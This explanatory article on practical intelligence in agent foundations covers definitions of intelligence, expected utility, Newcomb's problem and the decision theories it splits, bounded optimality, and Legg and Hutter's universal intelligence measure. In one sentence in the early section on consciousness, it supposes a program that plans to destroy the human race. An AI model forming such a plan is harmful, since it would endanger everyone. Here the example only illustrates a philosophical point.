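# Practical intelligence in agents: the ability to choose actions that further a given goal

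## What does it mean to call an agent practically intelligent?

Practical intelligence is the ability to choose actions that are likely to further a given goal. A chess player who wants to win shows it by finding strong moves, and a burglar who wants to get into a house shows it by picking the one window that nobody watches. It is a basic concept in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it takes for something to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. Researchers in artificial intelligence and economics use closely related concepts. Some authors call it "instrumental intelligence" or "instrumental rationality", where "instrumental" means serving as a means to something else.

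The definition matters because it refers to a goal without specifying which goals an agent should have. Bostrom (2012) needs this openness in *The Superintelligent Will* for his orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

### Agents, policies and goals

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", and his examples include humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. One might object that a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees belongs to whoever set the dial. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, considers the same objection about software and responds that precise definitions of "goal"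 and "belief" would let researchers measure the degree to which a system has either.

Whether an agent is practically intelligent is a separate question from whether it is conscious. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines someone who reads a program's code and works out that the program will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race. Learning that the code also produces some kind of machine consciousness would not change this person's prediction, because the prediction is based on the code.

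The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations from. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper on how to define intelligence for machines, illustrates this with a coin game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The policy "always guess one" therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing zero or always guessing two earns 25.

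A more elaborate policy counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins look biased. Suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads then come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so a player who notices the bias and switches to "two" earns on average twice as much as a player who sticks to "one". The set-up doesn't restrict how a policy works internally. Legg and Hutter allow it to be an algorithm, a set of probabilities over actions, or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard.

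A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about filing for its own sake, but it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else a person wants. One of his examples of a final goal is that of an artificial intelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An agent will routinely drop or replace its instrumental goals as it learns more, so picking good ones is part of its competence. The final goal is the standard for judging how well an agent chooses.

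Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, concede that something with no goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but point out that nobody could observe its intelligence, because it would have no consequences. They want a concept that applies to things people can test. In their framework, an agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, where a reward is a number that arrives with each observation and indicates how good the agent's present situation is. They compare this to training a dog with treats. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, but the trainer can set it almost any task by choosing what earns a treat.

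### Four wordings

Four short definitions recur in this literature. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). Legg and Hutter say it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Russell suggests that, roughly, a thing is intelligent to the degree that its behaviour "is likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived". Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", where means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would bring about a goal.

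Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, nearly all from psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. David Wechsler, who devised a widely used intelligence test, defined intelligence in terms of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined it in terms of skill in achieving whatever one wants to attain in life. (Sternberg also used "practical intelligence" more narrowly than agent foundations does, for one of three parts of the human mind, alongside the analytical and the creative.) Legg and Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with something outside itself; it involves success, and so some goal; and, since the definitions stress learning and adapting, the individual cannot know its surroundings fully in advance.

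This definition is fairly mainstream. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places it among many definitions that tie intelligence to performance in decision making. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists it alongside a later rival by Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's definition doesn't explicitly mention a goal, but anyone who thinks adaptation always serves a goal will consider the difference small.

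All four wordings tie intelligence to goals (Bostrom's through the "ends" in means-ends reasoning) without naming a particular goal. They also allow for degrees of intelligence and can apply to things that are not human. IQ does not extend to machines in the same way. Legg and Hutter observe that an IQ score only ranks a person against a population, which is of little use where some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. McCarthy adds that the tests would measure the wrong things in a computer, because a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits goes along with other intellectual abilities, while even a very limited computer can do it trivially. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, group the wordings of Bostrom, Legg and Hutter, and Russell as one notion, instrumental intelligence.

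These definitions are not quite interchangeable. If two couriers plan equally good routes but one has a faster van, that courier delivers more. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" seems meant to exclude the van from the comparison. Legg and Hutter can get the same result by counting the van as part of the environment and asking how each courier would do with the same one.

The accounts also differ on whether intelligence requires breadth. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, chose chess moves well enough to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. On their definition, that counts heavily against the machine. Russell's sentence does not require breadth, so Deep Blue does well on it as long as the goal is to win at ordinary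 chess. McCarthy's answer lies between these two. He thinks intelligence consists of many mechanisms, only some of which computers have, and he is content to call a program "somewhat intelligent".

Bostrom's wording also differs from the other three in listing what goes on inside the agent. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave this out. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and abstract thought, and allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. Russell goes further and credits the bacterium *E. coli* with a little intelligence. It alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling on the spot. When it senses that the concentration of glucose is rising, it swims longer and tumbles less, and when the concentration falls it does the opposite, so on the whole it travels towards food. For Russell, it is enough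 that this behaviour is likely to get the bacterium more glucose, given what it has sensed. It does no planning in any ordinary sense, and on Bostrom's wording it would hardly count as intelligent.

Russell acknowledges that this is very limited intelligence. If experimenters made every trail of glucose lead to a spot of phenol, which is poisonous to *E. coli*, the bacterium would keep following the trails because it cannot learn. He also presents its goal of getting more glucose as an assumption, marking it with "let's assume".

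### Expected utility

These definitions depend on words like "likely", and the standard way to make such words exact grew out of an old account of practical reasoning. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, deliberates only about how to heal, not whether to, and looks for the means that will produce the end most easily and best. Russell objects that this account leaves out uncertainty. He gives the example of a plan to buy a house by buying a lottery ticket and winning a million dollars. The plan is easy and would produce the end very well if it worked, but it almost certainly won't. A sensible plan for catching a flight can also fail, if the taxi breaks down. The two plans differ in how likely they are to work, so a theory of good choice has to be able to compare gambles.

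Seventeenth-century thinkers, including Antoine Arnauld, proposed comparing gambles by their average payoff. Russell gives the example of a 20% chance of $10, worth $2 on average, and a 5% chance of $100, worth $5. The second bet is better, and a gambler who faced the choice repeatedly would end up richer by taking it. The rule fails for large sums. Most people would rather have $10,000,000 for certain than a 1% chance of $1,000,000,100, although the gamble's average payoff is a dollar higher. When Russell asked his graduate students how likely the billion would have to be before they gave up a guaranteed ten million, they said about 50%, which makes the gamble's average payoff fifty times the guaranteed sum.

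In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that people care about how much good the money does them, and that a hundred times the money does much less than a hundred times the good. He called this quantity utility. In its modern form, a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how well it meets the goal. The goal need not involve money or self-interest. For example, if a person wants only to relieve the suffering of others, their utility function depends only on how much others suffer.

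The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. If an action can lead to outcomes 1, 2, …, *n*, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ and utilities *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, then

*expected utility* = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ.

In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule a foundation by proving that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers sausage pizza to plain, and plain to pineapple, also prefers sausage to pineapple. *Math for AI safety* still presents the agent that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected utility as one of two main traditions. The other describes agents as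 active predictors.

The best choice depends on the agent's utility function. Suppose a courier with ten parcels can either deliver 6 for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of delivering all 10 and a 50% chance of delivering none. If every parcel counts equally, utility is the number delivered. The sure option then has an expected utility of 6 and the gamble has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the courier should choose the sure option. But if only a full delivery counts, perhaps because the parcels are parts of a machine that needs all of them, utility is 1 for ten parcels and 0 for anything less. The sure option then has an expected utility of 0 and the gamble has 0.5, so the courier should gamble.

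The roads, the odds and the courier's skill at judging them are the same in both cases. Only the goal differs, and that changes the best action. In an intermediate case, where each parcel is worth 1 and a full delivery earns a bonus on top, the gamble is the better choice once the bonus is worth more than 2. So an onlooker who sees the courier take the gamble but doesn't know the goal cannot tell whether the choice was clever or foolish, because this kind of competence is always relative to a goal.

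The everyday phrase "most likely to succeed" fits when a goal is all or nothing, as with the machine parts, because expected utility is then the same as the probability of success. When a goal can be met to different degrees, no single event counts as success, so we have to use expected utility instead.

Critics of the theory often object that nobody knows all these probabilities and utilities or has time to multiply them. Russell replies that this confuses choosing the best action with choosing it by calculation. An eyelid that closes against an approaching finger does the right thing without calculating. A cyclist without brakes who has to hit one wall at ten miles per hour or another at twenty should pick the first, and can see this without any calculation because a faster crash makes serious injury more likely. Expected utility is a standard for judging an agent's actions from the outside,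 and nobody meets it in full. Russell notes that people cannot even find the right moves in chess, which has a small board and exact rules, so it makes sense to call an agent intelligent to some degree without requiring perfection.

### Choosing well and succeeding by luck

Suppose the courier for whom every parcel counts takes the gamble anyway, and all ten arrive. The choice was still poor, even though the result was good. The gambler will deliver more parcels than a cautious colleague on half of all days, but over a hundred days the colleague will deliver 600 and the gambler about 500. A single success is therefore weak evidence that an agent chooses well, much weaker than a long record.

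Legg and Hutter describe a game in which an intelligent player can do worse than a dim one. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" If the player answers "Yes", the questioner hands over the note. If the player answers "No", the questioner keeps it. He then does the same with the next note. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times, but will have settled on "Yes" by the thirteenth round. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "Yes" in that round. The intelligent player therefore dies, while a very dim player who has not noticed any connection between the answers and the money might happen to say "No" and live.

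Legg and Hutter judge an agent by whether it takes the actions "we would expect to be the most likely ones to lead to success", not by its results. Judged by results, the dim player would have shown more intelligence in that round. Legg and Hutter's own short definition, which mentions an "ability to achieve goals", could mislead if read as a tally of successes in particular situations. Russell's phrases "likely to achieve" and "given what it has perceived" are clearer. The questioner knows about the gun and can see that "No" is the better answer, but the player has to choose using the information available to the player.

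Some ignorance is still the result of poor choices, because looking for information is itself an action, and an agent can be bad at it. A courier who drives into a flood because no warning reached him is unlucky, but one who never opened the forecast on his phone made a poor choice earlier in the day. The player in the game had no such information to check.

The word "expect" raises a harder problem. After twelve rounds the player has seen that "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. Those observations fit the rule "Yes always wins", but they fit the rule "Yes wins until the thirteenth round, and then the questioner shoots" just as well. Ordinary intelligence tests have the same problem. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. Legg and Hutter give a formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, that produces the same four numbers and then 58. People prefer 10 because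 the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent has to rely on assumptions of this sort when its experience fits more than one rule. They build Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, into their mathematical measure of intelligence.

Others accept the link between intelligence and good decisions but reject this step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision making across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the mathematics that follows. The dispute also affects the informal definition, because judging whether an action is likely to succeed depends on a view of what the world is probably like. Two players with the same goal who have watched the same twelve rounds could disagree about the thirteenth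 answer without either making a mistake in reasoning.

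## Which action counts as the one most likely to further a goal?

Two agents can have the same goal, agree on every fact about their situation, and still disagree about which action is best. They may disagree about when an outcome depends on an action, because expected utility weights each outcome by its probability *if* the agent takes a given action, and that "if" can be read in more than one way. They may also differ in how fast they can think, and working out the best action can take so long that choosing a worse one sooner would have done more for the goal. The definition of practical intelligence therefore doesn't always single out a best action until someone specifies how to read the "if" and how fast the agent can think.

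### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that separates two readings of the "if", and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it to other philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes.

A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast what the agent will do. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

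| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most people find the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but they don't agree on what it is. According to Creature and Creator's web page *Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick found that the people he asked split almost evenly, and that many on each side thought the others were just being silly.

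One way to read the "if" is as a question about evidence: how likely is each outcome, given the news that the agent has taken this action? Philosophers call the resulting rule evidential decision theory. An agent who takes only the opaque box thereby has strong evidence that the predictor saw it coming and filled the box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the arithmetic:

*one box* = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

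*both boxes* = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

By the evidential rule, then, the agent should take one box. This holds even if the predictor is much less accurate. If she is right with probability *r*, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × *r* and that of taking both is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *r*, so taking one box is worth more whenever *r* is above 0.5005.

Causal decision theory reads the "if" as a question about what the action would bring about. Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's opinion, that the opaque box already holds the million. The choice cannot affect the contents, so *q* is the same whichever action the agent takes:

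*one box* = *q* × $1,000,000

*both boxes* = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever *q* is, since the bottom figure in each column of the table is $1,000 more than the top one. One action "dominates" another if it does better however the rest of the world turns out.

Arguments from dominance can go wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with a lazy student. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Causal theorists think dominance is a safe guide in Newcomb's problem because the choice there has no such influence.

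In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested calculating expected utility with the probability that the box *would be* full if the agent took one box, instead of the probability that it is full *given* that the agent takes one box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. Under both theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, and the theories differ only in which probabilities are used to calculate it.

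The causal reading is attractive mainly because an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) repeats a standard example. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them lung cancer. A woman who would enjoy smoking doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Under the evidential rule, she should refrain, because smoking would be a sign that she has it. She would then give up a pleasure without protecting herself from cancer. Some philosophers have adjusted the evidential rule so that she may smoke, but under the adjusted rule the agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes.

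Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the puzzle's structure also appears in a more familiar case, the prisoners' dilemma, once for each player. Suppose two people who reason exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with the other player's choice in place of the contents of the box. Neither player can influence the other, so defecting dominates. But each player's choice is excellent evidence of what the other will do, so by the evidential rule both should cooperate.

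### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The chief argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up with more money. Over many games they average $990,000 each, while people who take both average $11,000. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis has his opponents put this as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? The taunt is especially forceful if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, because all these people want money and those who take one box reliably get far more of it.

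Lewis would take both boxes, and he replies that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Only the people who took one box had a million available to them, and each of them could have taken another $1,000 as well. Nozick also favoured taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the same defence to the philosopher James Joyce, that the predictor rewards irrational people and a rational person who does badly as a result is not at fault.

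Lewis did not think that this reply should convert anyone. He looked for an argument that both sides would have to accept, but decided that the obvious one fails. In it, the predictor announces that from now on she will put the million in the box only for people who make the choice that the evidential rule forbids. If the agent believes her, making that choice becomes strong evidence that the million is in the box, so the evidential rule no longer forbids it and the announcement contradicts itself. A believer in the evidential rule can therefore consistently deny that anyone could foresee great riches going to the irrational choice. Lewis calls the result a standoff.

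Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't show that they chose better. Suppose an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed man who takes only the opaque box every month will become far richer than a green-eyed man who takes both, because he has better opportunities, even though he gives up $1,000 each time. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a brain scan, for instance, one-boxers tend to have some neural feature that leads the predictor to put the million in the box, just as blue eyes lead the observer to do so.

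Wells accepts that, by the evidential rule, a man who knows the colour of his own eyes should take both boxes. But the analogy is imperfect, because this man learns nothing about the box from his choice, while the agent in Newcomb's problem does. The question of whether this difference matters is roughly the same as the original dispute.

Wells's other argument is harder for the evidential side to dismiss, because in it everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free, which gains $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which loses $2,000 on average. Paying for it looks absurd. But after the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay, and then sets a light:

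- If the box holds the cheque and she expects the player to take it for free, she turns the light on.
- If the box holds the bill and she expects the player to pay, she turns the light off.
- Otherwise she tosses another coin to decide.

The player may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. If a player who follows the evidential rule sees the light on and pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to pay, so the light could be on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying for the box is therefore evidence of a certain gain of $3,000, while taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, she also pays for the box, because taking it for free is evidence of a certain loss of $4,000, while paying is evidence of an average loss of about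 $3,667.

She can foresee all this before she looks, so she pays $2,000 to keep the light hidden and stop herself from paying $3,000 for the box. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 overall on average. A player who follows the causal rule takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The larger winnings were not reserved for either player, since the coin gave both the same chances. So an appeal to average winnings supports the evidential rule in one game and the causal rule in another. Kment likewise holds, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, that Newcomb cases support the causal theory, that examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one, and that getting all of them right takes a new account.

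### Choosing a procedure instead of an act

Yudkowsky and Soares offer such an account, functional decision theory. Under it, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. (In the version they prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy.) Two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. A good predictor who models an agent's reasoning is like the second calculator, so when the agent imagines deciding differently, it should also imagine a different prediction. It therefore takes one box. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so in that case the agent smokes.

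Functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory in the case of a hitchhiker who is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Once he is in the city, paying neither brings him any further benefit nor is evidence of one, so under both the causal and the evidential rule he should keep the money. If he knows he would do this, he cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him behind. An agent who follows functional decision theory pays, and so gets the ride.

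Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory chiefly by its results. Wells's criticism applies to this defence, although Wells doesn't discuss the theory by name. In one of Wells's variants, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. People who look and still take only that box end up richer than people who follow the evidential rule, but Wells calls their behaviour insane and attributes their wealth to the opportunities the predictor gave them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection that a game is fair if it rewards people for *what* they are predicted to do, but not if it rewards them for *how* they decide. They also concede that their theory has a gap. An agent has to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from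 such a supposition.

### Ranking agents when the rules disagree

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem Eva always takes one box and Casey always takes both. If we rank them by what each can expect to win over many games, Eva is far ahead. If we rank them by how well each did with the boxes they actually faced, Casey is ahead, because he always takes the extra $1,000. Their goal and information are the same, so neither can determine who is more practically intelligent. To rank them, we have to specify whether we are scoring acts or the procedures that produce them, and how we connect an act to its consequences.

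Causal theorists can accept much of what is said in Eva's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition causes the predictor to fill it, but taking one box is still irrational when the time comes to choose. On this view Eva has the better disposition and Casey makes the better choice. The same distinction limits what a contest between theories can prove. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had the three theories compete in a simulation, and argues that the advantages of functional decision theory are robust. A causal theorist could accept that the results show which disposition is better to have and still defend taking two boxes.

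The disagreement leaves many comparisons between agents unaffected. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all three theories agree in simple settings, where the only events correlated with an action are the ones it causes. A courier choosing between two roads is normally in such a setting, so the better route planner of two couriers counts as more intelligent under any of the theories. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute, as one would expect if the theories rarely disagree about those decisions. The theories disagree when others can predict an agent or reason exactly as it does. The ranking of an agent that deals mostly with such others could therefore depend on which theory the judges adopt.

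### When thinking takes time

The expected-utility formula assigns a value to each action but doesn't account for the effort of finding the best one. The economist Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. He studied agents that "satisfice", meaning that they decide what level of success is good enough, search until they find an option that reaches it, and stop. For example, someone selling a house might decide to take the first offer above $300,000 without trying to work out whether a better one would come later.

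In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian say that Simon's work describes how many real agents behave but gives no general account of how an agent with limited resources *ought* to behave. They use chess to show why one is needed. A program could find the right move by searching every line of play to its end, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on the clock. No possible program can therefore meet the standard of always making the best move in time.

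An obvious repair is to count thinking as a cost and have the agent find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. The statistician I. J. Good proposed something like this. But finding the best amount of thinking is itself a problem that takes time to solve, and Russell and Subramanian note that it is often harder than the original one. They propose to judge programs instead of acts. An agent is "bounded-optimal" if, among all the programs that its machine can run, it runs one with the highest expected value in the environments it is likely to face. In symbols, for a machine *M* and a set of environments **E**, the best program is the *l* that maximises

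*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

Some program always meets this standard, because a computer's memory can hold only a finite number of programs. Of those that fit in eight megabytes, for example, at least one has the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian admit they can't say which.

Suppose that each second of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 unit. A careful search finds an option worth 10 but takes 8 seconds, so it yields 10 − 8 = 2. A reflex finds an option worth only 5 but takes 1 second, so it yields 5 − 1 = 4. The machine should run the reflex, even though the search finds a better option. Running the reflex and then the search would be worse than either alone, because it takes 9 seconds and yields 10 − 9 = 1. Russell and Subramanian prove that when value falls at a constant rate with time, and the machine has a fixed stock of procedures like these,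 the best program is always the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from delay.

A satisficer's result here depends on its standard. If it accepts anything worth at least 5, it takes the reflex's option and ends up with 4, but if it holds out for 8, it waits for the search and ends up with 2. The best program also depends on the machine. On one twice as fast, the search takes 4 seconds and yields 6, while the reflex takes half a second and yields 4.5, so searching is better. The two procedures tie on a machine 1.4 times as fast as the original.

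When an agent doesn't know how much time it has, thinking longer risks missing the deadline. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then act on the best answer it has. Running the procedures from fastest to slowest is worth 0.25 on average. Starting with the slowest produces an answer before the deadline only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average.

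Limited computation can change whether rational players cooperate. If two players with unlimited reasoning power play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, the only stable outcome is that both defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that if the players are simple machines, there is a stable outcome in which they mostly cooperate, as long as each machine's number of internal states is below a limit that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

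### Do resource limits belong in the definition?

Pei Wang's definition of intelligence mentions insufficient knowledge and resources because he thinks every real system is short of both, and that intelligence consists in coping with the shortage. A system that already knew everything relevant and had time to check every option could follow a fixed routine. It might always succeed, but it would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition.

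Legg and Hutter consider the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every agent is already subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, because someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence, though they regard getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation as a key aim of artificial intelligence.

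The rat is a good argument against dividing an agent's achievements by the size of its brain. The argument that measuring computation separately is superfluous is weaker. It holds if the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, because slow thinking then leads to poor results. But Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their formal measure does not test how much computation an agent uses, and AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score on it. Their measure gives a move that took a century to compute as much credit as the same move made in a second.

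Much of the dispute depends on what someone wants to compare. If the slow machine and the machine twice as fast in the taxi example both run the reflex, the slow one earns 4 and the fast one earns 4.5. The fast machine is more intelligent if we judge by what each achieves. But the slow machine is running the best program available to it, while the fast one could have earned 6 by searching. A customer choosing between the machines only needs to know what each earns, but an engineer deciding which program to rewrite needs to know how much more each machine could earn with a better program.

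## How can practical intelligence be measured when the goal is known?

A chess rating measures how well a player pursues one goal in one game. To measure practical intelligence more broadly, we have to combine results from many tasks into a single number, which means deciding how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a different measure, based on how rarely an outcome as good as the agent's would occur by chance.

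### The value of a policy

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, the agent responds with an action *a*, and together they produce a history:

*o*₁ *r*₁ *a*₁ *o*₂ *r*₂ *a*₂ *o*₃ *r*₃ *a*₃ …

The policy, written *π*, gives the probability of each next action after any such history. The environment, written *μ*, gives the probability of each next observation and reward. In the game with two fair coins, for example, a guess of one head wins half the time under *μ*, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1. Rewards represent the goal, so a full description of an environment includes what the agent is supposed to achieve.

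Rewards arrive over time, which makes it hard to say which of two agents did better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 in every round. The explorer is behind after 100 rounds, with a total of 36 to the other agent's 90, but ahead after 1,000 rounds, with 936 to 900.

A common solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. But if rewards shrink by 5% a round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and Legg and Hutter object that for any such limit there is a task that requires looking further. (Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.) They instead consider only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value *V* of a policy in an environment is then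 the total reward it can expect there:

*V* = expected value of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …) ≤ 1

### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities some program can calculate. Such an environment can still be random, since a program can specify that a coin lands heads half the time without predicting any particular toss. They leave out environments that no program can describe, because no computer could run a test in one and most would have little structure for an agent to learn.

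There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity, which they measure with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string.

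The complexity *K* of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and the environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. To get the *universal intelligence* of a policy, Legg and Hutter multiply its value in each environment by the environment's weight and add up the results:

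Υ(*π*) = sum of 2⁻ᴷ × *V* over all computable environments

This need not conflict with the usual practice of testing intelligence with hard problems, because an environment can be complex without being hard. Legg and Hutter imagine one where actions and observations are related in many complex ways, but the reward is always the maximum, whatever the agent does. An agent could hardly predict what it would see next, yet it would earn a perfect score by doing nothing. They consider a problem hard when even its simplest good solution is complex.

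They weight environments by simplicity because they want the test to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor. Occam's razor concerns which description of the world to believe, not how complicated the best plan is. If environments in which the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 58 counted for more than those in which it continues with 10, the test would reward agents for guessing 58.

### The slide game

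Legg and Hutter check their measure on a series of simple agents, each a little more capable than the one before:

- The random agent picks every action at random.
- The table learner records how much reward followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
- The longer-memory agent does the same, but its table covers the last two rounds.
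- The two-step planner also has the longer table, but it tries to maximise the sum of the next two rewards instead of just the next one.

A longer memory helps in a game that rewards the agent whenever it chooses a different action from last time. The best strategy is to alternate between two actions, but the table learner can't find it because its table doesn't include its previous action.

Planning helps on a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest or climb. In round *k* (the number of the round, unrelated to the complexity *K*), resting earns 2⁻ᵏ/16 and climbing earns nothing. An agent at the top always slides down in the next round, whatever it does, and earns the full 2⁻ᵏ for that round. Over two rounds, starting at the bottom in round *k*, the totals are:

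*rest, then rest* = 2⁻ᵏ/16 + 2⁻ᵏ/32 ≈ 0.09 × 2⁻ᵏ

*climb, then slide* = 0 + 2⁻ᵏ/2 = 0.5 × 2⁻ᵏ

Over the whole game, an agent that climbs whenever it can earns 1/3, more than five times the 1/16 (about 0.06) that an agent earns by always resting. But an agent that looks only at the next reward will rest.

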